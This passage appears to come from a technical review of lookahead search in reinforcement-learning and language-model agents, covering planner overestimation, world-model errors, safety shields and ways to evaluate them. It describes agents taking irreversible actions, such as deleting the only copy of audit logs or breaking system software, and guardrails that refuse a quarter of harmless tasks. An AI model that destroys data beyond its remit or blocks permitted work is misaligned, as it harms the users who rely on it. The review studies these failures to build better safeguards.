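Adding the planner made MR.Q worse on 16 of 17 tasks but made TD-MPC2 better on 12. Model accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because MR.Q's model predicted the next state more accurately on most tasks. The table shows the error in the predicted return, which the planner uses to rank action sequences, for some of the tasks. Scores for Ant, a four-legged robot, run into the thousands, while the other tasks have a maximum score of 1,000.

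| Task | Error in predicted return, MR.Q | Error in predicted return, TD-MPC2 | Effect of planner, MR.Q | Effect of planner, TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, stand | 4.0 | 41.2 | −757 | +234 |
| Humanoid, walk | 14.9 | 40.6 | −291 | +273 |
| Walker, run | 12.5 | 12.2 | −263 | +158 |
| Dog, stand | 15.5 | 3.7 | −238 | −349 |
| Ant | 136.9 | 538.9 | +166 | −1,901 |

On the humanoid standing task, MR.Q's predictions were ten times more accurate than TD-MPC2's, yet the planner lowered MR.Q's score by more than half.

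### Values for a policy that doesn't act

Chang and colleagues' explanation lies in how the agents learn their values. Both train the value function Q towards a target of the form

$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

where r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it reached, and π(s′) is the action that the policy network would take there. When MR.Q acts on its policy, it soon tries π(s′) or something close to it. If Q is too high for that action, the disappointing result enters the data and lowers the estimate.

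When the planner chooses actions in place of the policy π, the agent may not take π(s′) in s′, so the data may never show the result of that action. The overestimate then goes uncorrected, and the training rule passes it back to earlier states. The planner also favors sequences that end in overrated states. Using the planner's action in the target would remove the mismatch but would require a separate search for each of the 256 examples in a batch.

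To test this, the researchers took 50 states and the actions chosen in them from each trained agent's behaviour, then ran the real simulator 100 times from each state-action pair. They compared the average return with the learned value. Adding the planner to MR.Q produced large overestimates on nearly every task. The overestimate was smallest on Ant, the only task where the planner helped MR.Q. TD-MPC2 overestimated less in general, but its overestimates were still high on the five tasks where its own planner hurt performance.

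This is a correlation across a small number of tasks. Poor performance could itself make the values look too high, because the researchers compared them with the returns the agent earned. Changing how the agent estimates values is a better test.

### Taking the minimum of ten value functions

Their modified agent, MRS.Q, has ten value functions and always uses the lowest of the ten estimates. It does so both in the training target and in the planner's leaf value, so the score of a three-step sequence is

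$$\sum_{t=0}^{2}\gamma^tR_t+\gamma^3\min_{i\in\{1,\dots,10\}}Q_i\big(s_3,\pi(s_3)\big)$$

Suppose two sequences have equal predicted rewards. The first leaf's ten estimates range from 9 to 11 and average 10, while the second's range from 6 to 18 and average 12. Averaging favours the second leaf, but taking the minimum favours the first because it penalises disagreement among the estimates. Disagreement tends to be greatest where the agent has little data.

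MR.Q already used the lower of two estimates in training. TD-MPC2 has five value functions, but it uses the lower estimate from a random pair in training and an average in the planner. MRS.Q also drops MR.Q's random exploration noise, changes how the network encodes states, and gives more weight in training to predicting when an episode ends.

Chang and colleagues trained each agent ten times on more than 50 tasks, for a million steps each. The Gym column covers five standard robot tasks, with scores scaled so that an older algorithm, TD3, gets 1. The Control Suite column covers 28 tasks, and the two HumanoidBench columns cover a humanoid robot with and without hands. Scores in these last three columns are average returns divided by 1,000.

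| Agent | Planner? | Gym | Control Suite | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q avoids the collapse that the planner caused in MR.Q, and it has a large advantage on the humanoid with hands, where the next best of the eight agents in the full comparison scored 0.44. The case for searching is weaker elsewhere. On Gym, the confidence intervals of MRS.Q and the search-free MR.Q overlap, and on Control Suite, the search-free MR.Q did slightly better. BMPC, which trains its policy to imitate the planner's actions, had the best score on Control Suite, 0.86. Chang and colleagues argue against imitation because the planner's actions change quickly during training, but it worked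 well on those tasks.

The ablations support using pessimistic value estimates. With two value functions instead of ten, the score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, but by only 0.04 on Control Suite. Going from ten to twenty made little difference. When the planner used the average of the ten estimates while training still used the minimum, the Gym score fell from 1.54 to 0.82 in the detailed results, though the drop is only 0.33 in the summary table. Using the minimum of ten in TD-MPC2 raised its average score on each of the four benchmarks by 0.02 to 0.11.

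None of the ablations removes the planner from MRS.Q, so part of its gain over MR.Q may come from better values, which would also help an agent that never searches. This matters in practice because search is slow. On one Gym task, training took 10 hours for MR.Q, 16 hours for MR.Q with ten value functions, and 53 hours for MRS.Q.

The minimum also covers only what happens after the third step. The planner uses the predicted rewards for the first three steps without adjustment, along with the model's prediction of whether the episode ends. If the model fails to predict that the robot will fall on step two, a cautious estimate from ten value functions doesn't correct the mistake.

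### More optimisation, little more progress

Errors in the world model can mislead a search in the same way. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated four-legged robot that must find its way through a maze using camera images. Its planner starts with random action sequences and adjusts them in up to 90 small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the predicted distance to the goal.

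The researchers stopped the planner at different points in 720 situations and carried out its plans in the real simulator. The actual error, a squared distance from the goal in the model's internal representation, was 25.3 before any adjustment, 23.0 after 10 steps, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error fell throughout. By the end it was 6.7, which was too low by 16.7, nearly twice the earlier gap of 8.6.

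Let C be the true cost of plan a, and ε(a) the amount by which the model underestimates it. The predicted cost is C(a) − ε(a), and the direction that reduces it fastest is

$$-\nabla C(a)+\nabla\varepsilon(a)$$

The first term improves the plan, and the second increases the prediction error. Once the easy improvements are gone, the second term can outweigh the first. Pandya's block-pushing robot showed a similar gap, achieving 1.2 pixels of progress when 10.9 were predicted.

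A second experiment tested whether the model could still distinguish good plans from bad ones. In each of 300 situations, the researchers took eight plans from each of three sources: the planner, recorded behaviour from similar situations, and a network trained to propose plans for a given goal. They executed all the plans from the same starting point. Random choice would pick the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

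| Source of plans | Correlation of predicted and actual ranking | Model picks the best plan | Actual error of the chosen plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-step planner | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded behaviour | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Proposal network | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model did no better than chance at ranking plans that the planner had already optimised. This may be partly because eight optimised plans differ less in real quality and so are harder to rank. Recorded plans were the easiest to rank, but they weren't chosen with the goal in mind, so even the selected ones did badly.

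Liu and colleagues therefore let the proposal network supply the plans and use the world model mainly to choose between them. The planner can also adjust each proposal for a few steps, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. In 450 episodes with three separately trained world models, the original 90-step planner reached the goal 67.6% of the time. Using a single proposal succeeded in 44.7% of episodes, choosing from a pool of proposals in 78.7%, and adjusting a smaller pool for five steps in 89.1%. The last method needed about a twenty-sixth of the original planner's computation.

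In a separate test with one of the models, success rose from 84.0% with no adjustment steps to 94.7% after two, then fell to 90.7% after twenty. Starting the original planner from five times as many random sequences didn't help (70.0% against 72.0%). The right amount of optimisation also depends on the task. In one version of a task where a robot arm had to move a cube, picking from the pool always succeeded, and five adjustment steps on the smaller pool lowered success to 92.0%. A single proposal was also enough there, so the robot didn't need to search.

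### The one error that matters

A search can have this problem even when the average prediction error is low, because the average can hide errors in the variables that determine which action to take. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) demonstrates this in an 8 × 8 grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, and six describe distractions, such as an object that moves at random.

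The researchers built 48 models by adding different amounts of noise to the relevant and irrelevant numbers, and trained seven more from data. A planner searched all 256 sequences of four moves in each of the 48 noisy models and used exact leaf values, so the model was the only source of error. Two models had nearly the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but the agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the first, whose noise was all in the irrelevant numbers, and 37% with the second.

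Wang and colleagues propose measuring *decision-relevant prediction error* instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in\text{relevant}}w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

Here ŝ and s are the predicted and true states, H is ten steps, and w_j is the weight of variable j. Across all 55 models, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.84 with success, compared with −0.25 for total error. Marking each variable as relevant or irrelevant worked as well as calculating exact weights.

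Which details are relevant depends on the task. In a second version, a colour that had been a distraction determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. Noise on the colour reduced success from 97% to 82%, and in one illustrated episode the agent walked into the hazard. A model with the same amount of noise on a feature that was still a distraction succeeded 97% of the time, although its total error was slightly higher.

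In the hazard example, the model overrated a bad branch, but rare events can also cause a model to underrate the best one. One model learned from 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but when the agent reached the key, the model predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. Every route through the door therefore looked worthless, and the agent never reached the goal.

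Searching deeper made relevant errors more harmful because the planner used each faulty prediction as input to the next. Irrelevant errors did no harm at any depth.

The measure has a serious limitation. Most of the 55 models had artificial noise, and neither measure correctly ranked the seven trained ones. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error (0.011) succeeded only 4% of the time. It had learned only the relevant variables, and its predictions became inaccurate once the simulation left familiar states. Attempts to estimate relevance from data also failed. For a train, this suggests checking predictions of specific events, such as wheels slipping during hard braking, because an average over ordinary driving would barely reflect them.

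### What each remedy gives up

Pessimistic values are the best-tested remedy for overestimation, but they also penalize good actions that the agent has rarely tried. They help little where overestimation is mild, as on Control Suite. *Searching Beyond the Data* (2026) examined a search that picks teams for a multiplayer battle game. The search's forecasts weren't too high on average, but errors in its value function still led to worse choices, and it did 1.6 points worse than a search that knew each team's true value. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not have changed those choices.

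A short horizon limits both the number of sequences and the build-up of model errors, but it makes the search depend more on the leaf value. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent moves along the curve (s, s²) towards a goal at (2, 4), and each plan can increase s by at most 0.625. The leaf value is the squared distance to the goal. At s = −1 this distance is 18, and the longest possible move raises it to about 20.5 because the route first leads away from the goal. Standing still therefore scores best, and the agent never moves, even with a perfect simulator and search.

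The same thing happened with learned models. On four simulated tasks with distant goals, a short search scored by distance to the final goal succeeded 9.2% of the time. With the same world model and planner, aiming at a nearby point on a similar recorded route raised success to 59.8%. On every task, two rounds of search towards the nearby point did better than thirty towards the final goal. This method requires recordings of routes that lead to similar goals.

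Comparing fewer candidates reduces selection bias, from 1.54 with ten equal actions to 0.56 with two, but it can also leave out good actions. In the maze, cutting the pool from 100–200 proposals per level to 8–16 lowered success from 78.7% to 68.7%. Using fewer candidates works best when they are selected by something other than the faulty score, such as the proposal network.

A search that stays near the policy or the recorded data, as MuZero's does, avoids unreliable predictions but can rule out better actions. In the team-picking game, applying such a rule while the search was choosing lost 2.7 points, more than the 1.6 points lost to errors in the value function.

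### Why pessimism about reward doesn't make an action safe

A pessimistic value is a low estimate of reward, so it misses any danger the reward leaves out. In the earlier train example, accelerating was worth 12 and coasting 10, but accelerating broke the speed limit. Suppose ten value functions put accelerating between 11 and 13 and coasting between 9 and 11. Taking the minimum for each action gives 11 and 9, so the train still accelerates. All ten estimates can be accurate, because the reward has no penalty for speeding.

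Even if the reward includes accidents, ten networks trained on the same data can all be wrong about the same situations. If no recorded trip includes braking on ice, all ten may predict a value that is far too high. The minimum is also used only to rank actions, so the search still picks one when every option is dangerous.

For estimates of danger, unlike estimates of reward, the cautious choice is the highest one. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield for Atari games uses the lower of two danger estimates, so it is more likely to miss a danger.

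Selection bias affects safety checks too. Suppose the search rejects any action whose accident risk, estimated from 50 rollouts, exceeds 10%. An action with a true risk of 15% passes this test about 22% of the time. If the search tests ten such actions independently, at least one passes about 92% of the time. So if no safe action is available, the agent will probably take an unsafe one that was lucky in the simulations. Testing the chosen action again with 50 new rollouts reduces the chance of accepting it to 22%, if the agent switches to its fallback policy after a failure instead of trying the next action.

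## Lookahead by language-model agents

Language-model agents browse websites, call software tools and operate computers. Most of what they observe is text, such as the contents of a web page or the output of a command, so they can also look ahead in text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey these methods. They define a *text world model* as one that takes the current state and a candidate action and returns a description of the next state. The usual procedure has three steps:

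1. The agent proposes a few candidate actions.
2. A language model, often the same one, predicts the result of each.
3. A judge, usually a further call to a language model, scores the predictions. The agent takes the best action or revises the ones that the judge rejects.

Most of these simulated futures are one step long, so the judge's score is a leaf value that has to account for everything after the first step. Longer simulations accumulate errors. In the Diplomacy study by Ni and colleagues, most models predicted almost no complete board correctly after five steps.

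### One irreversible action

Suppose a user asks an agent to free 10 GB of disk space so that a backup can run. The agent finds a 12 GB folder of old log files and considers three actions. The scores, from 1 to 9, are invented.

| Candidate action | Predicted result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the log folder | The command finishes without an error; 12 GB are free | 9 |
| Move the log folder to an archive drive | Copying takes 20 minutes; then 12 GB are free | 7 |
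| Empty the browser cache | 2 GB are free, which isn't enough | 3 |

The agent deletes the folder. All three predictions are correct, but the folder held the only copy of records an auditor will want in six months. A delete command produces the same output whether the files are worthless or irreplaceable, so even a perfect prediction of the next screen would not show the harm.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) mentions log deletion, which makes later audits impossible. In another example, an agent sets up a Python project by changing the version of Python that the operating system uses. The project runs, but the change breaks other software, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system.

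SafePred's world model therefore predicts both what the screen will show after each action and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it creates a problem the agent can't undo. The world model also receives written safety rules and lists any that the action would break. With a rule about keeping audit records, SafePred could reject the deletion and leave the agent to choose between the other two actions. If every candidate is too risky, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The published pseudocode has no step for when all attempts fail, so a designer would have to add a fallback, such as asking the user.

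The agent can still miss the harm if its world model lacks the information that the folder is the only copy. The change may also trigger actions in other software. *World of Workflows* tests whether models can predict such chains of side effects in company systems, and Li and colleagues report that current models often can't. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (2026) reports that models trained on past behaviour get worse when a company changes its rules, while agents that look up the current rules are more robust. In the example, the agent could search for another copy before predicting anything.

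### Prediction for search and prediction for veto

Li and colleagues distinguish two uses of a text world model. As a *simulator*, it generates possible futures, and the agent chooses its action by comparing them. As a *verifier*, it predicts the result of an action the agent has already proposed. The agent may then execute, revise or replace that action.

The survey classifies ranking several proposals as verification. But an agent that takes the highest-ranked proposal is subject to the same selection bias as a search. A veto that allows repeated revisions has the same problem, because one version of a harmful action may eventually pass by chance.

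### Two designs for search

Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *WebATLAS*, rely on recorded results instead of imagined web pages. Before the test, exploring agents click through the websites, and the program stores what each action led to. During a task, a planner divides the goal into subgoals, an actor proposes actions, and a critic looks up their recorded results, for several steps if necessary. It multiplies the value V of each simulated path by a confidence factor for every step:

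$$\tilde V=V\prod_{(s,a)}\big(1-U(s,a)\big)$$

Here U is the uncertainty about a step. A path worth 0.8 whose two steps have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.5 scores 0.36. A path worth 0.6 whose two steps each have an uncertainty of 0.05 scores 0.54, so the agent takes this more familiar path.

WebATLAS completed 63.0% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a test on simulated websites. The previous best agent completed 53.9%, and the base agent that WebATLAS builds on completed 47.9%. Adding only the stored results raised the base agent's success to 57.4% when a language model summarised them first, but with raw web pages instead of summaries, success fell to 44.8%. The full system also adds a planner and lookahead. Cheng and colleagues didn't test the planner and stored results without lookahead, so the contribution of lookahead alone is unclear.

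The paper describes the critic as choosing the safest action that advances the goal, but its experiments didn't measure harm. If no explorer has tried an action, the lookup returns a generic placeholder, which can't contain a warning about that action. An explorer can record what a deletion does only by deleting something.

In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicts the results of actions using facts from experience. After each episode, the model writes short facts that would have helped, such as the position of a hole in a frozen lake. The program keeps a fact only if it improves the model's predictions for the episode just finished. The agent then searches a tree of possible actions. For example, a tree three steps deep with four actions at each node takes up to 84 simulated steps.

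The table shows total reward over 300 steps, with 95% confidence intervals, in three kinds of text game. ReAct is a standard agent that reasons before acting, and Tree of Thoughts is an existing search method.

| Method | Frozen lake | Crafting | Household A | Household B | Household C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and search | 31.8 ± 20.4 | 150.3 ± 44.9 | 21.3 ± 9.5 | 22.9 ± 12.1 | 19.5 ± 8.4 |
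| Facts only | 20.2 ± 12.2 | 149.7 ± 55.5 | 4.7 ± 2.5 | 15.5 ± 6.5 | 10.6 ± 3.7 |
| Tree of Thoughts | −56.2 ± 4.8 | 51.4 ± 118.6 | 1.0 ± 0.9 | 2.8 ± 0.6 | 5.2 ± 1.8 |
| ReAct | −265.2 ± 33.6 | 92.0 ± 57.2 | 12.6 ± 0.4 | 12.8 ± 0.5 | 12.5 ± 0.4 |

Adding search to the facts clearly helped only in household A; elsewhere the intervals overlap. Tree of Thoughts did worse than ReAct in all three household tasks, which fits Holt and colleagues' finding that lookahead without facts can reduce performance. The paper gives the number of runs as ten in one place and three in another.

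The agent learned where the holes were by falling into them. This is acceptable in a game, but an agent that learned about audit records this way would have to destroy some first.

### Agents with a perfect simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process images and text try out actions in an exact copy of the environment, so wrong predictions can't explain the results. The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating rooms, controlling a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. The models could use the simulator at any time.

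| Model | Cases in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | >99% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

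Access to the simulator made six of the nine models worse. The paper's abstract gives the largest fall as 5%, but Llama-4-Maverick lost 8 percentage points. The no-worse guarantee doesn't apply even though the simulator is perfect, because the agent isn't required to take the action with the best simulated return.

Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused about 15% of the simulations. Some agents planned repeatedly without making progress, misread the results or tested only the idea they already favoured. Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, though difficult tasks could cause both the extra calls and the failures. Requiring a simulation before every action lowered average success on all four tasks.

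Training an agent to write out simulated futures may not make its lookahead reliable. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a small model trained on such examples copied their form without learning to predict accurately. They instead trained the model to predict first, then taught it the format, and finally rewarded it for accurate forecasts and for confidence that matched the outcome. This approach beat other training methods on search and mathematics tasks, but they didn't test whether it prevents harm.

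### What a model's own prediction adds

Even when lookahead improves success, accurate prediction may not be the reason. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They kept the same judge and changed only the note beside each candidate action. Versions of the note included the model's own prediction, the true result, and several placebos.

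The first test used 1,590 single decisions, each with four candidate actions, one of them impossible. A planning program calculated which action was best. The table shows how often each model chose that action.

| Note beside each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
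| Own predictions, swapped between actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| True result, with success and failure reversed | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
| True result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The models clearly used the notes, because true results helped and misleading ones hurt. But their own predictions were no more useful than neutral text. Llama-8B predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. In one case, the agent was already at a bin where it had seen the CD it needed. It predicted that going to the bin would reveal the CD, so this useless move scored higher than picking the CD up. The two larger models identified most impossible actions, but mainly ones they already ranked last.

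A prediction from a better-informed model did help. Qwen-27B's predictions raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points, whereas Llama-8B's predictions lowered Qwen-27B's by 3.3.

Chen and Chen then ran the two larger models on 134 complete games. Here the models proposed their own candidate actions.

| Method | Qwen-27B: games won | Gemma-31B: games won |
|---|---|---|
| No lookahead or ranking | 74.6% | 77.6% |
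| Ranking without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Ranking with a statement of intent | 86.6% | 73.9% |
| Ranking with a reminder of earlier observations | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Ranking with own prediction | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Ranking with the true result | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Qwen-27B did as well with its own predictions as with the true results, even though two thirds of the objects it expected to find weren't there. A reminder containing no prediction produced 6.0 of the 9.0 points gained. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions mainly repeat what the agent already knows when it has to choose. In a long game, this keeps it from searching the same places again. Success fell to 76.1% when the predictions were swapped, so they also have to match the actions.

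The two-thirds figure is an approximate measure of how well a reminder works by itself. It comes from one run of each method, in which the reminder produced eight extra wins and the predictions produced twelve. For Gemma-31B, the reminder recovered only a quarter of the gain, and the model's own predictions only brought it back to about the level it reached without lookahead.

If the same explanation holds for safety, an agent that doesn't know a folder contains the only copy of some records is unlikely to learn this by writing its own prediction. ALFWorld can't test this, because a bad choice there usually wastes only a step or two.

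### Harm avoided and tasks completed

Few studies of text-based lookahead measure both harm and task success. Three from 2026 do, and each tests a method that predicts risk before the agent acts.

Chen and colleagues report that SafePred achieved safety above 97.6% on two benchmarks for computer-using agents. On one of them, WASP, it also improved task performance by 21.4% over guards that consider only the current screen and action. Chen and colleagues class every attack in WASP as a short-term risk, so that result is not evidence that SafePred foresees delayed harm.

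*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) protects agents that operate mobile phones. It first checks the user's request for risks. Then, before each action, an 8-billion-parameter model predicts and describes the next screen and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task, so the agent can't look for an alternative.

The SeerGuard evaluation tested three agents on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk tasks and combined the results into weighted scores. The table below gives approximate rates calculated back from those scores. Each cell shows the rate without SeerGuard, then with it.

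| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini-3.1 | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3.1 each completed about a quarter fewer harmless tasks with it. Yu and colleagues call this loss in usability minimal, which is hard to accept. In a separate test on recorded phone sessions, the model detected 79% of the unsafe sessions and wrongly flagged about 40% of the safe ones. If one session in 100 were unsafe, about 98% of the model's alarms would be false.

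Yu and colleagues didn't test their model without the predicted screens, so the benefit may come from its safety training. A related model trained to predict screens but not to recognise risks was worse at detecting unsafe sessions than the model both started from.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhao who designed the train controller) is the most direct test of prediction. It compared agents with no predictions, agents that could consult predictions as advice, and agents whose actions needed approval based on a prediction. The table shows scores out of 100 for office-style computer tasks.

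| Model | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: veto | Completion: no prediction | Completion: veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The veto improved safety for all four models, though GLM's task completion fell by 8.4 points. The veto used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as acting without predictions. Advice had mixed effects. Agents usually changed their action after reading a prediction, but this made the action safer in at most 20% of cases.

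In simulated household tasks, the veto raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0% but lowered it for the other three models. Some of these differences may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra's share fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when advice was available, but the model never consulted the advice in these tasks, so the predictions can't have caused the fall.

Zhao and colleagues also found that models could have good overall accuracy and still miss many risky cases, especially when predicting further ahead. For example, if 5 actions in 100 are harmful, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all the harmful ones.

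Safety gains sometimes persisted even when the researchers corrupted the predictions. The agents may have become more careful because they received a warning or had to reconsider, regardless of what was predicted. Even predictions verified in a sandbox didn't prevent all later violations, because verifying one action doesn't make the next one safe.

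## How to test whether lookahead is helping

When a controller combines a policy, a shield and a search, good results may come from any of the three. Five runs, in this order, show what the search adds and where it goes wrong:

1. Run the policy alone.
2. Add the shield, with a simple rule for replacing rejected actions, such as taking the closest safe one.
3. Add the search.
4. Replace the learned simulator with the true one and change nothing else.
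5. Replace the learned leaf value with measured returns.

The difference between the second and third runs is the effect of the search. For a language-model agent, one more run should replace the predictions with neutral text, as Chen and Chen did.

### Comparing versions on the same episodes

Every version should face the same starting positions, obstacles and random events. McNemar's test then compares two versions by counting the episodes in which only one of them succeeds. Suppose the search succeeds in 14 episodes where the shield alone fails, and fails in 4 where the shield alone succeeds. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only 3% of the time.

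Success totals can hide differences between individual trials. *When to Refine* (2026) compares 5 and 30 rounds of search on 32 trials of a cube-moving task. Each search succeeded in 25 trials, including three where the other failed. The longer search took 7.3 seconds per batch of trials and the shorter one took 2.2. The tester should therefore record computing time too, including the time taken by the slowest decisions.

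All versions should also observe the world equally often, because replanning can help by itself. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), repeated small searches reached the goal in 89.6% of episodes on one navigation task, compared with 77.1% for a single search with almost five times as many candidates. On a block-pushing task, the single large search did better, with 67.4% compared with 36.1%.

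The main measure should combine safety and success. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) tested three planners for a simulated rescue robot on the same 500 maps.

| Planner | Missions completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No safety margin | 97.2% | 50.2% |
| Fixed safety margin | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| Margin that adapts to the terrain | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The first planner looks best on completion alone, and the two cautious planners avoided every collision with walls and victims. The adaptive margin is clearly better only on the combined measure.

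On 250 other simulated missions, Dimša and colleagues compared a learned policy with and without a shield. The policy alone had 117.7 collisions per mission. With the shield, it had no collisions with walls or victims, but it completed only 30% of missions. The program didn't count collisions with fire in this test.

### Replacing the learned parts

If the search does badly with the learned simulator but well with the true one, the learned simulator is the problem. If results improve only when measured returns replace the leaf value, the leaf value is the problem. If neither replacement helps, the search may not be trying any good actions.

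In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) made the first replacement on two simulated tasks. Success rose from 66.2% to 76.8% when the agent had to push a cube, but fell from 87.7% to 85.5% when it had to pass through a doorway. In 127 of the 139 remaining failures with the cube and 86 of 87 with the doorway, none of the recorded candidate plans would have reached the goal, so better predictions can't fix those failures.

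The starting point of the search can matter just as much. Even with an exact simulator, Pandya's block-pushing robot covered only 49.4% of the target when it searched around its previous plan, compared with 89.9% when it searched around the policy's proposal.

The test result can also depend on the conditions. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) reports that using an exact simulator recovered most of the successes lost after small changes to the physics of a pushing task. It recovered fewer as the changes grew, so the candidate plans and the horizon also needed changing.

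To measure returns for the fifth run, the tester continues each simulated future from its leaf in the true simulator several times and averages the results. This takes too long for normal operation but is feasible for a sample of decisions. If the leaf value is meant to estimate the base policy's return, the continuations should follow that policy. Chang and colleagues instead measured the returns of the agent's real behaviour, which also picks up errors in the assumed behaviour.

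Physical systems have no true simulator. A detailed engineering simulator can stand in for one, but the test won't reveal errors that this simulator shares with the one used for lookahead.

### Scoring a known solution

A tester who knows one successful plan for a failed task can classify the failure as a search failure or a scoring failure. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this by scoring the known plan with the planner's own scoring function. If the known plan scores better than every plan the planner tried, the planner missed a plan it would have ranked highest, which is a search failure. Otherwise, the planner scored some other plan at least as high as the successful one, which is a scoring failure.

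On a block-pushing task, 17 of 20 failures were search failures, while on a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 were scoring failures. The scoring function for the robot-arm tasks worked well on the real outcomes of plans, separating successes from failures with an accuracy of 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On predicted outcomes, its accuracy was only 0.54.

This distinction predicted whether more search would help. In block pushing, a search four times as large raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On the arm tasks, the larger search found plans that were predicted to score better in 108 of 112 cases, yet successes fell from 45 to 43.

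The label depends on the known plan and on the candidates tried, so a search failure doesn't guarantee that a larger search will succeed. The label also depends on the model. When Jia and colleagues stored one model's numbers with only 4 bits of precision, the share of scoring failures in block pushing rose from 22% to 91%.

### Model error and search error

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, split a planner's failure rate into two parts without needing known solutions. They call the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with the same world model, scoring function and computing budget the *model error*. The rest of the actual planner's failure rate is its *search error*.

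Nobody can test every planner, so neither quantity can be measured exactly. But any alternative planner gives a bound on both. If F₀ is the original planner's failure rate and F₁ the alternative's, then

$$E_{\text{model}}\le F_1,\qquad E_{\text{search}}\ge F_0-F_1$$

The models in Yin and colleagues' study read actions in blocks of five. The original planner drew the five actions independently, so they partly cancelled out. The alternative drew one action and repeated it five times. Over 1,188 episodes per planner, failures fell from 135 to 61. Search error therefore accounts for at least 74 of the 135 failures, or 55%. Allowing for chance, they estimate with 95% confidence that the share is at least 38%.

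Some of the other 61 failures may not be due to the model, because an even better planner might avoid them. "Model error" also includes faults in the scoring function and failures due to the limited budget. If a planner picks an overrated plan that another planner would have avoided, the failure counts as search error, although Jia and colleagues would probably label it a scoring failure.

The split also can't show whether to search at all, because it compares only planners that rely on the world model and leaves out the base policy. A planner with no search error could still do worse than the policy alone.

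### Symptoms and causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted return is far above achieved return | Errors in the simulator or leaf value, or selection among noisy estimates | Score the chosen actions again with new rollouts in the true simulator |
| Results get worse with more depth or more candidates | The search is exploiting prediction errors | Vary the number of candidates drawn from one fixed set |
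| Safety cost falls, but so do completed tasks or episode lengths | The agent stops early | Count only runs that are both safe and complete |
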